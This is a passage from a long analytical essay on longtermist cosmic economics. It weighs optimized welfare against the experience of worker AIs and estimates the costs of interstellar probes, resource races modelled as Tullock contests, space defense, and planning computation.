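Barnett rejected Greenblatt's conclusion, though he had not meant to say that most value would come from AIs' labor. He argued that an AI that gives itself intense pleasure for selfish reasons adds as much happiness as one that creates another happy AI out of kindness. So he saw no reason to treat economic consumption as negligible compared with altruism.

Greenblatt objected that selfish beings who don't want to create others remain few, and that ten billion humans are probably a very inefficient way to produce moral value. If each of them used a billion-tonne computer to simulate their own bliss, they would use 10¹⁹ tonnes of matter in total, while the stars of the Milky Way weigh about 10³⁸ tonnes. Barnett replied that this could favor AIs that don't share human preferences, since a huge population of them, each consuming little, might contain more welfare than a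 small population of very rich humans. Greenblatt considered both amounts of welfare negligible compared with deliberately optimized value. He also doubted that AIs trained by current methods would want anything for the sake of their own experience, and thought they would more likely want to bring about certain outcomes.

However, selfish desires can grow without limit. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether future people would aim at what is good, gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. One such person could fill a galaxy with copies. Greenblatt's point about numbers fails for people like this, but the experience they create is still optimized, so this exception doesn't give by-products more weight.

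Barnett also argued that AIs could have more moral value per unit of matter or energy than humans, because engineers could make them very compact. Shah agreed that there is reason to expect this, but thought it had no bearing on whether AIs would aim at welfare. The comparison with humans also doesn't determine r, because a working AI could have a thousand times the welfare density of a human and still fall far short of hedonium.

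### Who would buy the computers

Even if only a minority wants to create welfare, it might end up with most of the computers. Greenblatt imagined that people with 10 percent of all resources want to do as much good as possible, while those with the other 90 percent compete for status. The status seekers might bid up the price of land on Earth or the most impressive-looking stars, neither of which takes much computation. The altruists could then buy computation cheaply.

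The altruists' share of computation depends on what else the majority wants. Suppose the altruists hold 10 percent of all wealth and put all of it into computation, while the status seekers hold the rest and put in 5 percent of theirs. The altruists then get about 69 percent of the computers. If the status seekers put in half their wealth, the altruists get only 18 percent. Greenblatt granted that fashion could make computation a status good. He thought this unlikely unless people reflected heavily on their values, and in that case he expected more altruism too.

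Forethought accepts part of this reasoning, agreeing that very rich people should eventually direct most of their resources to whichever desire is hardest to satisfy. But that desire might be to collect galaxies, build endless shrines to themselves, or own more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival. Forethought roughly guesses that if one person in N is an altruist, altruists make up about 10 in N of the people whose desires scale with resources. If one person in a thousand is an altruist and wealth is equal, the others in this group would have about 99 times as much money as the altruists to bid for resources.

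Greenblatt also noted that the richest people already devote large fractions of their wealth to what they claim is altruism, and guessed that these fractions would grow. But by Forethought's figures, billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, which is 6 percent of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion in wealth would earn annually at a 5 percent return.

### Probes that starve

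Commenters on Shulman's 2012 post about the Eudaimonians and the Locusts debated a similar question. One asked whether the colonizing probes might be sentient. If every probe that ran out of energy felt something like starving to death, and the colonists had to use most of their resources on defense, total welfare could be negative even though the colonists had set out to create happiness.

Shulman answered that a probe consists mostly of engines, fuel, reaction mass and protection against meteors, which leaves less room for computation. He said that solar panels, antimatter factories and weapons wouldn't do much computing for their size either. The critic agreed about the machinery but argued that the best software for controlling it would plausibly contain error signals and make decisions, such as settling for a closer star when energy ran low. The critic still conceded that Shulman was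 probably right overall, if the colonists were mostly benevolent and meant to create sentient beings for their own sake. Shulman replied that he had already allowed for the control software. Even if its experience were about as bad as possible, he argued, it would have far fewer resources than the beings created later and would run at higher temperatures, which makes computing less efficient.

Some invented figures show how large the difference in resources could be. Suppose a colony launches a million probes, and a one-tonne computer in each suffers for 1,000 years before it fails. That makes a billion tonne-years of suffering. Ceres, the largest asteroid, weighs about 10¹⁸ tonnes. If the colony turned it into similar computers and ran them happily for one year, they would produce a billion times as much experience, even if it was no more intense than the probes' suffering.

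Shulman's answer is therefore strong for probes, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about welfare density. It is weaker for planning and defense computers in settled systems, which could run as long as the hedonium and be just as cold. For these computers, the argument that hedonium outweighs by-products has to rely on the by-products' smaller share of computation or lower welfare density.

Shulman used density to answer another of the critic's worries, that people might run cruel simulations for entertainment. He expected that people would pay to offset such harms, as they now buy carbon offsets, and that a passionate minority could use hedonium to offset a much larger amount of unpleasant simulation. If hedonium produced a million times as much happiness per unit of computation as a game's characters produced misery, the offset would need only a millionth of the game's computation.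 Someone who thinks that one being's happiness cannot make up for another's suffering would reject the trade, however large the offset.

### Hitting a target without aiming at it

Greenblatt defended the density claim on the general principle that people will mostly get what they specifically try to make, because "optimization is extremely powerful." A simple model in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, helps explain why. It treats the value of a future as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, each averages 0.5, but the product averages only about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the others scores just 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above roughly 0.48.

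The same model can describe the welfare density of a machine. The factors might be how many of its operations contribute to experience, how strong the experience is, how long it lasts, and how little of the opposite feeling is mixed in. Someone building hedonium or dolorium would maximize every factor, while someone building a welder would set them to whatever makes the best welds. With ten factors, the average product is about one in a thousand.

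But the factors in a real machine might not be independent. If hard problems require minds that are both highly aware and strongly motivated, working on them would raise several factors together. *Convergence and Compromise* says that hitting a narrow target without aiming at it would be an extraordinary coincidence unless something explains it. The paper gives flight as an example that has an explanation. No agent was trying to produce flight, but it evolved more than once because it helped animals reproduce.

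Pain may be another such case. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), also from Forethought, notes that it is much easier to cause a human terrible pain than rapturous joy. An animal can lose all its chances to reproduce within minutes but can't gain nearly as much that quickly, so selection pressure was stronger for dangers to feel terrible than for successes to feel wonderful. Evolution produced agony without optimizing for suffering, which suggests that working systems could come closer to dolorium than to hedonium, though nobody knows how close human agony is to the physical limit. A robot with a backup copy also loses much less than an animal when destroyed, so its designers would have less reason to give it such strong pain signals.

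*Beyond Existential Risk* rejects the argument that r is very small because nearly every possible arrangement of matter has no value. Almost no arrangement of matter is a working car either, but General Motors still makes cars. A civilization's computers likewise would not be random arrangements of matter. The relevant comparison is between the best use of resources and the likely uses, some of which may involve intelligent minds at work.

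### When nobody is optimizing

If a civilization puts all its computation into means, as the paperclip maximizer does, *a* equals 1 and the formula above divides by zero. Hedonium might be a trillion times as dense as the feelings of a mining robot, but if nobody makes any, its density matters only when comparing that future with other possible ones.

Barnett thought AIs might well want to create happy minds even if they didn't share human preferences, because creating lots of good experiences is a fairly simple aim that many conscious beings could arrive at. Shah was less hopeful. He argued that some humans have this aim partly because humans feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, and that AIs may lack some or all of these.

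Many outcomes also lie between a galaxy of paperclips and a galaxy of hedonium. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that different groups might divide up space, and that those who optimize for value could control anything from none of it to all of it. If they controlled a thousandth of the computation, they would have to produce about a thousand times as much value per unit of computation just to equal the ordinary experience spread through the rest.

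A civilization can also want to create good lives without trying to get the most welfare from each computation. Shulman's critic noted that the Eudaimonians' rich, happy lives would probably be a much less efficient use of resources than hedonium. Greenblatt guessed that even two agents who both maximize good experience could disagree so much about what is best that each would consider the other's results 100 times less valuable per computation, or worse. The welfare per computation of deliberately created happy lives could therefore be much closer to that of the civilization's workers than a comparison with hedonium suggests.

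Optimized experience could also be bad. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, far fewer people are likely to try to maximize the bad than the good, but Knutsson suggests that hardware for producing pain might be cheaper or easier to create than hardware for pleasure. Even a civilization where nobody values suffering could deliberately produce it by carrying out threats. Forethought warns that if bad experiences count for more than good ones, threats that use only a small share of resources could destroy most of the future's value.

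### How much denser the best experience is

The result now depends on r. *Beyond Existential Risk* asks whether the best uses of resources are, on average, more than a thousand times as valuable as other likely uses with positive value. If only pleasure matters, some of the evidence comes from reports of extreme experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Fyodor Dostoevsky wrote that a few seconds of the bliss he felt during epileptic episodes might be worth ten years of life. If "a few seconds" means five, ten years is about 60 million times as long. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both men were probably exaggerating.

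In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If intensity kept halving down the list, the eleventh experience would be about a thousandth as intense as the first, but this comparison covered only the top two.

Other evidence suggests a smaller range. People's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some sign that pleasure does too. If so, making a pleasant stimulus a thousand times stronger adds only three times as much pleasure as making it ten times stronger. Different kinds of experience could still differ greatly in how good they are. Holding a newborn might be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

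*Beyond Existential Risk* also proposes a test in which you choose either ten years as good as the best moments of your life or a gamble with a 99.9 percent chance of ten neutral years and a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best experience possible. If the best possible experience were more than a thousand times as good as your best moments, the gamble would have the higher expected value. According to the essay, most people would probably find the safe option better, or at least not clearly worse. But they may be unable to imagine what they would be giving up by choosing it, since human brains didn't evolve to reach the greatest possible happiness. The essay takes no position on the thousandfold claim and suggests that other theories of what makes life go well are even harder to assess.

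Averaging over the uncertainty doesn't settle the ratio either, because the result depends on which value we hold fixed. Suppose we give a 90 percent chance to the best use being 10 times as valuable as ordinary work, a 9 percent chance to 1,000 times, and a 1 percent chance to 100,000 times. If we hold the value of ordinary work fixed, the best use is about 1,100 times as good on average, and more than 90 percent of that figure comes from the 1 percent case. If we hold the value of the best use fixed, ordinary work is worth about 9 percent as much on average, which makes the best use about 11 times as good. Philosophers don't agree on which quantity to hold fixed when comparing theories of value.

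The weight given to suffering also matters more if the ratio is low. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) tentatively estimates that, given uncertainty about ethics, bad experiences should count about 4 to 10 times as much as good ones. At a weight of 10, hedonium that is 100,000 times as dense as the suffering of workers would still matter 10,000 times as much per computation, but hedonium that is only 10 times as dense would matter just as much as the suffering.

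## What expansion and defense would cost

If the best possible experience is only ten times as dense as workers' experience, the amount of work a civilization has to do matters a great deal. For expansion and defense, we can start by using textbook physics formulas to calculate the energy a probe needs. Estimating how much rivals would waste on outdoing each other is harder and requires some game theory.

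### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take to send a self-copying probe to every galaxy still within reach. Their plan begins by taking Mercury apart. A square kilometer of solar panels on the planet powers the first mines, which supply material for more solar collectors. These orbit the Sun and beam power back for more mining. If it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector, taking Mercury apart takes 31 years and produces a *Dyson swarm*, a cloud of collectors that captures most of the Sun's light. They assume that a third of this energy is usable and that half of the usable energy becomes the probes' kinetic energy.

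The essential part of each probe is the replicator, which lands and makes copies. Armstrong and Sandberg chose a mass of 30 grams for it, noting that a one-gram acorn can build a tree. Their upper limit was 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design. Launchers at home accelerate the probes, but each probe carries a rocket for stopping. The launch times below assume that the whole swarm is devoted to launching probes.

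| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicators | Launch time, 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years, so even the slowest launch in the table uses only about two millionths of its remaining light. Each probe that arrives then launches probes to the stars of the galaxy it has reached, on a similar timescale. Two or three generations of replicators reach nearly every star, which leaves little time for the kind of selection in Hanson's model.

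Dust is one of the weakest points in the plan. At 99 percent of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is

e^(dAρ),

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies this comes to about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg allowed 40. But the density is in the exponent. If such grains were ten times as common, the number would be 31 multiplied by itself ten times, or hundreds of trillions, and sending that many to every galaxy would occupy the swarm for about five billion years. Armstrong and Sandberg warn that leaving our local group of galaxies would then become problematic. Slower probes cope much better. At 80 percent of light speed the formula asks for fewer than two probes per galaxy, so ten times the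 dust raises the number to about 1,000 at most, and the launch to about four months.

### Dividing a launch budget

A civilization in a hurry might spend more to go faster. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, asked how much speed it could buy. Suppose that it sets aside a mass R for launching and can turn matter completely into energy. It makes a fraction f of R into probes and uses the remainder to power them. A mass M moving at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)Mc², where

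γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

is the *Lorentz factor*. It is 1 for an object at rest, 2 at 87 percent of light speed and 10 at 99.5 percent. The energy given to the probes must equal the energy released by the fuel:

(γ − 1) × fRc² = (1 − f) × Rc²

This simplifies to γ = 1/f. A civilization that turns half its budget into probes can send them at 87 percent of light speed. If it turns 1 percent into probes, it can send them at 99.995 percent of light speed.

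An f of 0.1 means that the civilization burns 90 percent of its launch budget, not 90 percent of everything it owns. That budget could be a single asteroid. If the civilization owns the Milky Way and sets aside one star for launching, it burns nine-tenths of one star out of more than a hundred billion. The equation does not determine how large R should be, which depends on how many probes the civilization sends, how heavy they are and who else is racing.

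Sandberg also asked how to divide the energy among probes so that the last one arrives as early as possible. Sending them all at the same speed is wasteful, because those with a short way to go arrive long before the others. It is better to make speed proportional to distance, so that they all arrive together, and to give the energy saved to the probes with the farthest to go. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, suppose that the outermost probes travel at almost the speed of light. A probe aimed at a fraction x of the greatest distance then has a Lorentz factor of 1/√(1 − x²). Since most of a sphere's volume is near its surface, the density of targets at x is 3x², and the average Lorentz factor is

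∫ 3x²/√(1 − x²) dx, from 0 to 1 = 3π/4 ≈ 2.36.

The same energy balance as before gives f = 1/2.36, or about 0.42. Sandberg's published limit is 2/(3π − 2), or about 0.27, which corresponds to a γ of 3.7. This limit doesn't follow from the paper's own energy formula, and the last step seems to have dropped a factor of one half. With either number, pushing f below the limit can't make the last probe arrive noticeably sooner, because the outermost probes already travel at nearly light speed. The extra energy can only speed up probes with shorter distances to travel.

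Even at a γ of 3.7, one star goes a long way. The Sun's mass would be enough to launch about 54,000 tonnes of probe toward each of the 10²² stars that Sandberg counts in the reachable universe. (The paper gives a tenth of this, apparently another slip.)

### Stopping and surviving

Probes also have to stop, and fuel for braking adds to the mass at launch. With a perfect rocket, which turns all its fuel into light, the launch mass is at least

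√((1 + v/c)/(1 − v/c))

times the payload. That is 3.7 times at a γ of 2 and about 20 times at a γ of 10. Ordinary rockets do far worse. To stop a 30-gram replicator from 99 percent of light speed, Armstrong and Sandberg need about 3 kilograms with antimatter, but more than a billion tonnes with fusion. A probe might avoid much of this by braking with a magnetic sail. On the longest journeys, the expansion of the universe does some of the braking.

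Dust sets another limit. If a collision must not release more energy than holds the probe together, then

γ ≤ 1 + km/(m_d c²),

where m is the probe's mass, m_d the grain's mass and k the energy that binds each kilogram of the probe, about 66 million joules for diamond. To survive a grain of 2.5 micrograms, a probe needs to weigh at least 3.4 kilograms at a γ of 2 and 31 kilograms at a γ of 10. Thin gas is a problem too, because it heats the probe like a particle beam. By Sandberg's estimate, a one-meter cube reaches the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, while a long, thin probe with a front of one square centimeter could get to 96.

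There is probably a top speed for anything built of ordinary matter, which limits how much an expanding civilization can usefully burn. Sandberg considered a γ of 100 million, at which the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang would begin to create matter and antimatter when it met the probe. The resources of a single solar system are enough for a γ of 2. Reaching a γ of 100 million would take 100 million times as much, so 100 million solar systems would be enough, or less than a thousandth of the Milky Way.

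### When the richer side wins

If two groups have the same technology, start from the same place, and can each see what the other is doing, the richer group wins. It can send the same number of probes to the same targets and use its extra resources to make them faster. If the poorer group gives up most targets to reach a few first, the richer group can do the same. The poorer group then has little reason to launch at all, so the rivalry might waste very little.

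Secrecy and mistakes make the outcome less certain. In one of Sandberg's examples, the richer group uses 80 percent of a solar system to reach a star 200 light-years away in 240 years. The poorer group can reach only 55 percent of light speed, so it would take about 360 years. But if it first spends between 7 and 40 years settling nearby systems, it can launch from there with far more energy and get to the star first, in as little as 214 years. The richer group could have prevented this by gathering resources nearby before setting out.

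An early launch can also lose to a later, faster one. Over a billion light-years, a gain in speed of one part in a billion makes up for a year's delay. Sandberg therefore expects rational rivals to wait until their technology is mature, unless the weaker side thinks it can leave unnoticed.

Being richer helps less once everyone's probes travel at the top speed. Each extra probe then adds another chance of getting through before a rival's.

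### Burning galaxies to win a galaxy

A toy model from an online debate among AI safety researchers gives an idea of how much two rivals might spend on such tickets. Each owns half of one galaxy, and they compete for a second, empty one. The first burns an amount a of its holdings on colonization and the second burns b. Each wins a part of the new galaxy in proportion to what it burned, so the first ends up with

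(0.5 − a) + a/(a + b).

A rival gains by burning a little more as long as the extra amount wins more than it uses up. The first rival therefore stops where b/(a + b)² = 1, and the second where a/(a + b)² = 1. Since the rivals are alike, a = b = 0.25. Each burns half of its holdings and wins half of the new galaxy, ending with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had burned nothing and split the new galaxy evenly, each would have had a whole galaxy's worth. Together they destroy half of what they started with, which is a quarter of the two galaxies.

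Economists call this a *Tullock contest*, after Gordon Tullock, who used it to study lobbying. In the general version, n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's share is proportional to its spending raised to the power r. The exponent measures how strongly spending affects the outcome. If r is 1, doubling one's spending doubles the odds, and if r is 0.1, it improves them by only 7 percent. Each rival spends rV(n − 1)/n², so together they spend a fraction

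r(n − 1)/n

of the prize.

| Number of rivals | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 25% | 50% |
| 10 | 9% | 45% | 90% |
| 100 | 9.9% | 49.5% | 99% |

This result holds only if the rivals choose their spending at the same time, have enough resources to cover it, lose it whether or not they win, and value what they keep as much as what they capture. It also requires that r be no more than n/(n − 1). Above that, rivals who all followed the formula would together spend more than the prize was worth, and each would do better to stay out.

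The fraction is a share of the prize, so the share of their total holdings that the rivals lose depends on how much they already own. If two rivals hold 100 galaxies between them and compete for one more, they burn half a galaxy, or about 0.5 percent of the total. If they fight this way over nearly every galaxy they ever own, their losses approach half of everything.

More would be burned if one side were one of Shulman's Locusts. If the Locust values new territory twice as much as the resources it burns, while its opponent values them equally, the Locust burns 0.44 of a galaxy and its opponent burns 0.22. The total burned rises from half a galaxy to two-thirds, and the Locust wins two-thirds of the new galaxy.

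### What more spending can buy

Critics of the toy model doubted that anyone could use so much fuel. They argued that a small fraction of a civilization's resources is enough to send an enormous number of probes at nearly the speed of light, and that burning more would hardly help. In the contest's terms, r would be close to zero for all but the first tiny part of the budget.

Relativity mostly supports them. Near the speed of light, giving a probe ten times the energy cuts its lag behind a beam of light to a hundredth. The figures below leave out fuel for braking.

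| Lorentz factor | Mass used per kilogram of probe | Lag behind light after a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 kilograms | 5 million years |
| 100 | 100 kilograms | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 tonne | 500 years |
| 10,000 | 10 tonnes | 5 years |

The first few steps in the table are well worth taking in a race. But a settler needs decades to get a new star system working (Armstrong and Sandberg estimated about 40 years), so the lag at the bottom of the table is already shorter than the building time. A star like the Sun has a mass of 2 × 10²⁷ tonnes, so even a rival determined to win by a day would have trouble burning a noticeable part of one on speed alone, if dust and heat allowed such speeds at all.

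The toy model's defender replied that when more speed is no longer worth the resources, a rival can still send more colony ships, or warships to escort them. The defender added that the critics seemed to assume either that probes can cross the whole universe in one flight or that settlers take millions of years to use up a star. If flights beyond ten times the usual distance between galaxies are impractical, and if small black holes can quickly turn a star's matter into energy, colonies far behind the frontier would keep finding new targets within reach and would have the fuel to fight over them.

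War can also destroy resources. Black holes might make resources worth more when one owner holds them all. The entropy a black hole can absorb limits how much computing waste it can carry away, and this capacity grows with the square of its mass. Two rivals with half the mass each would together have only half the capacity of a single owner, so each would have an extra reason to want everything. They could avoid the loss by sharing one black hole, if they trusted each other enough.

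*Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the EA Forum, describes a still more wasteful race. Its ships collect matter and copy themselves in flight, rather than coasting to a distant galaxy before they start building, and they carry whole societies that keep improving the engines. To use the matter they pass, they have to accelerate it to their own speed by throwing other matter backward, which leaves that other matter hard for anyone coming later to use. The post concludes that, without coordination, perhaps most of the resources in reach would end up as rocket fuel.

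One commenter replied that going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes an extraordinary amount of energy for very little extra distance. A ship needs about three and a half times as much kinetic energy to go 0.9 percent faster. If it lengthens its route by more than that to visit stars along the way, it will arrive after a slower ship flying straight. The post's author thought that ships could make such stops rarely, and that even a small gain in speed adds up over billions of light-years. The faster ship does gain about nine million years per billion light-years. But, as the commenter's point implies, it has to avoid long detours to keep that lead, which limits how much fuel it can pick up and burn.

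The advantage of sending more ships is the strongest reason to expect expansion to use a lot of resources. Extra ships matter most if the first to arrive can't hold the star it has reached. A thousand ships that arrive a year later may take the star if it is undefended, but may be useless otherwise.

### Attack and defense between stars

Sandberg assumes that nobody in the race can take a system once someone else has settled it. The main reason is deterrence. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can also destroy what it owns, so a losing defender could leave the invader with nothing in return for the resources it used. Making the threat takes few resources unless the defender has to carry it out. The threat probably has to be automatic to be believable, since a defender that has already lost gains nothing by destroying its own system. It also doesn't deter an attacker that wants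 the defender gone and doesn't want the resources.

Whether the defender would lose at all is a separate question. In a 2026 talk, Wiblin went through AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of a war between two equally advanced civilizations, one filling the Milky Way and the other the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away.

The attacker's laser beams would arrive without warning. If a whole galaxy could focus 10³⁵ watts on the Earth, it would take about a millisecond to deliver enough energy to blow the planet apart. (Wiblin says a few microseconds, which doesn't fit those figures.) But the attacker sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to get there. The attacker could hit a star or planet, whose path is predictable, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random.

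Projectiles can steer toward a moving target, but they are slower than light. One launched from Andromeda at 90 percent of light speed arrives nearly 280,000 years after the light from its launch. The defender can make it miss with a slight push instead of destroying it. An invasion fleet is even worse for the attacker, because it has to carry fuel to slow down and its exhaust makes it visible for thousands of years.

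Wiblin concludes that a prepared defender has a strong advantage, that conquest would use up more resources than it gained, and that few resources would go to waste in the long run. Even a paperclip maximizer would end up with more paperclips if it didn't try to conquer others.

*Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, an anonymous critique of Millidge's essay, identifies major errors in the physics but accepts the conclusion as probably right. One of its objections is that laser beams spread, so an attacker would need a mirror at least 10¹⁴ meters across, hundreds of times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. That figure looks far too large. For light with a wavelength of one micrometer, the standard formula gives about 10¹¹ meters for a spot 300 kilometers in radius, or roughly two-thirds of the distance to the Sun. A mirror only 1,000 kilometers across would spread the beam over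 a spot 29 million kilometers in radius. At 10³⁵ watts, even that beam could destroy the Earth in less than a day, so planets are vulnerable even without perfect focusing.

According to the critique, pushing aside a million-tonne projectile could take 10²⁰ joules, far more than the "gentle nudge" Millidge described. But launching that projectile at 90 percent of light speed takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

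A more serious objection is that the analysis assumes equal rivals, when unequal ones are more likely. An attacker with a thousand galaxies could send more projectiles at once than the defender's lasers could stop. Distance also matters, because between neighboring stars the attacker's information is years old instead of millions of years old, and random movements have much less time to add up. Close to home, the attacker may have the advantage. *In Defense of Space Offense* (Kleitz, 2025) argues that conflict between states in outer space favors whoever seizes the initiative, and that the best defense is an immediate counterattack. Satellites near the Earth have the same weaknesses as Millidge's planets, since they follow predictable paths and an enemy can see them almost without delay.

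Other civilizations might also deter an attacker. According to Nautilus, Janne Korhonen, one of very few people to have written about interstellar military strategy, argued in 2013 that an attack is unlikely partly because neighbors might see it and join in.

If defense does win, its greatest drawback may be that the civilization must give up large, efficient structures that can't dodge an attack. Wiblin's prepared defender takes its stars apart and spreads the hydrogen among billions of moving habitats, so its computers are farther apart and signals between them take longer. These losses barely affect the instrumental share. If dispersal reduces computation for both means and ends by a fifth, the share stays the same.

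### Agreements that bind

Rivals who foresee a wasteful contest have a reason to prevent it. In the contest over the second galaxy, each would gain a quarter of a galaxy from an agreement to burn nothing, so it would be worth spending up to that much to enforce it. Promises alone are unlikely to be enough, because each would be tempted to cheat. If one burns nothing and the other burns a tiny amount, the cheater gets the whole prize and ends up with nearly 1.5 galaxies, while its partner has 0.5.

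Negotiation can also favor whoever is more willing to risk destroying everything. Suppose A values its own victory at 3 and B's victory at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value mutual destruction at 0. A moves first and can give in, wait, or attack, which brings a 60 percent chance of victory and a 40 percent chance of mutual destruction. If A waits, B gets the same options, and if both wait, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

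B would attack, because 60 percent of 3 is more than half of 3. A foresees this and expects 1.2 from waiting, 1.8 from attacking, and 2 from giving in, so it gives in at once. Neither side burns anything, but A, which cared about more than its own victory, gets none of the prize.

Distance and the slowing growth that Hanson pointed to both make agreements harder to enforce. Sandberg warns that rivals need good rules before they lose contact. A group with enough speed and enough of a head start can settle galaxies that its pursuers can never reach. Treaties also can't bind a civilization that nobody has met yet.

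Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a dominant group could stop others from escaping its rules by sending "police probes" to most of the universe first, even if it had no other use for the territory. The probes could remain there unobtrusively and stop anyone from breaking the rules. By the figures in Armstrong and Sandberg's table, launching them would take one star's energy output for between half an hour and 11,400 years. The probes would then have to keep watch for as long as the rules were supposed to last.

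## How much computation planning, prediction and upkeep need

Like the police probes' watch, planning, forecasting and repair could continue long after expansion ends, so even a low rate of computing would add up. The rate would depend on how much the civilization gains by thinking a little more.

### When to stop thinking

In 1991 the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald defined the *value of computation* as the expected improvement in an agent's choice minus what the agent gives up by computing. According to *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), a rational agent runs whichever computation has the highest value, and acts once no computation has a positive value. A civilization that uses a unit of computation for thinking gives up what that unit would have produced for its final goal. Under this rule, it would keep thinking until the expected gain from one more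 unit equals that loss, which is Omohundro's resource balance principle applied to thinking.

A hedonium builder that owned the Milky Way would have stars weighing about as much as 50 billion Suns. A better plan could raise the galaxy's total output of pleasure by one part in a billion, or as much as 50 Suns could power over their lifetimes. If each round of search finds half of the remaining improvement, the first round gains 25 Suns' worth, the second 12.5, and so on. The builder would stop when the next round would use more fuel than it gains.

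| Fuel used by one round of search | Rounds worth running | Share of the galaxy's fuel |
|---|---|---|
| 30 Suns | 0 | 0 |
| 10 Suns | 2 | 1 in 2.5 billion |
| 1 Sun | 5 | 1 in 10 billion |
| A billionth of a Sun | 35 | About 1 in 10¹⁸ |

An easy search uses little computation because it soon finds nearly everything, and a very hard one uses none because it isn't worth starting. Even tiny shares are large in absolute terms. Five Suns give off more than ten quadrillion times the power that all living human brains use.

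*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves a general limit of this kind. It depends on the *value of perfect information*, which is how much better an agent would do on average if it knew everything relevant before choosing. Under the best policy, the expected number of computations is at most this value divided by the value given up to run one computation. A plan worth a billionth of a galaxy therefore can't justify using more than a billionth of the galaxy on average. The limit doesn't restrict the most basic planning, since a civilization that never planned would produce nothing. But it implies that anyone who expects half of all computation to go to planning must also expect planning to at least double what the other half achieves.

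An unlucky agent can still use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth. In one of Hay and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It can simulate the uncertain option, and if each simulation reduces its payoff by a suitable amount, it should continue until it has seen two more successes than failures, or the reverse. Each pair of simulations has a 4 in 9 chance of giving one success and one failure, which cancel out (the paper gives one in three, apparently a slip). About one agent in 3,300 gets ten such pairs in a row. That agent knows no more than it did at the start, so it should continue, however much computation it has already used. A civilization that makes billions of separate decisions can expect such runs to average out.

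The rule can also go wrong if the agent looks only one computation ahead. Hay and colleagues point out that such an agent tends to stop too early, because changing its mind often takes several computations. Half a blueprint may be worth nothing, so the agent has to compare the value of the whole blueprint with the computation needed to finish it. Working out exactly how much to compute takes computation too. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, a 2018 paper, warns that working this out perfectly can be worse than not doing it at all, since a good planner may reach the same solution either way. A sensible civilization would probably use rough rules to decide how much to compute.

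### Why planning might be cheap

A civilization can design a good computer or furnace once and build it around 100 billion stars. This divides the design work per star by 100 billion, but it also makes every improvement worth 100 billion times as much, which gives a reason to design further. Planning's share of the budget therefore depends on how quickly its returns fall. If each round of work finds half of the remaining improvement, building around 100 billion stars instead of one justifies only about 37 more rounds, and planning's share becomes negligible. If 1 percent more planning always raises the yield by 0.1 percent, planning takes about 9 percent of the budget, however many stars there are.

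*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses records from five fields and finds that steady gains in performance required exponentially more computing power. Ten times as much computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess, 246 more in Go, and an improvement of a third of a degree in three-day weather forecasts. Chess illustrates why, because each extra move a program looks ahead multiplies the number of positions it must consider. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means considering 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means a million.

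Under this pattern, the planning share is easy to estimate. If every tenfold increase in planning adds a fraction *a* to the civilization's yield, the best share is about

a/2.3,

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. If a tenfold increase adds 10 percent, planning takes about 4 percent of the budget. If it adds one part in a billion, planning takes about four parts in ten billion. The difficulty is that Thompson and colleagues mostly measured skill and accuracy, not how much more people got of what they wanted. One of their results was also much larger. Ten times the computing raised the oil company BP's drilling success rate by 43 percentage points, although a success rate can't rise that much more than twice.

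Planning might still take a lot of computation if the problems are hard enough. Scheduling and routing belong to a class of problems called *NP-hard*, for which nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Many estimates of the minimum time such problems require relied on the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted it in October 2026 with a new algorithm. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the estimates have lost their support but could still be true. The algorithm also doesn't speed up the search for the shortest route through n cities, where the best general methods take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

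The algorithm also doesn't make real logic problems easier. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and the observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

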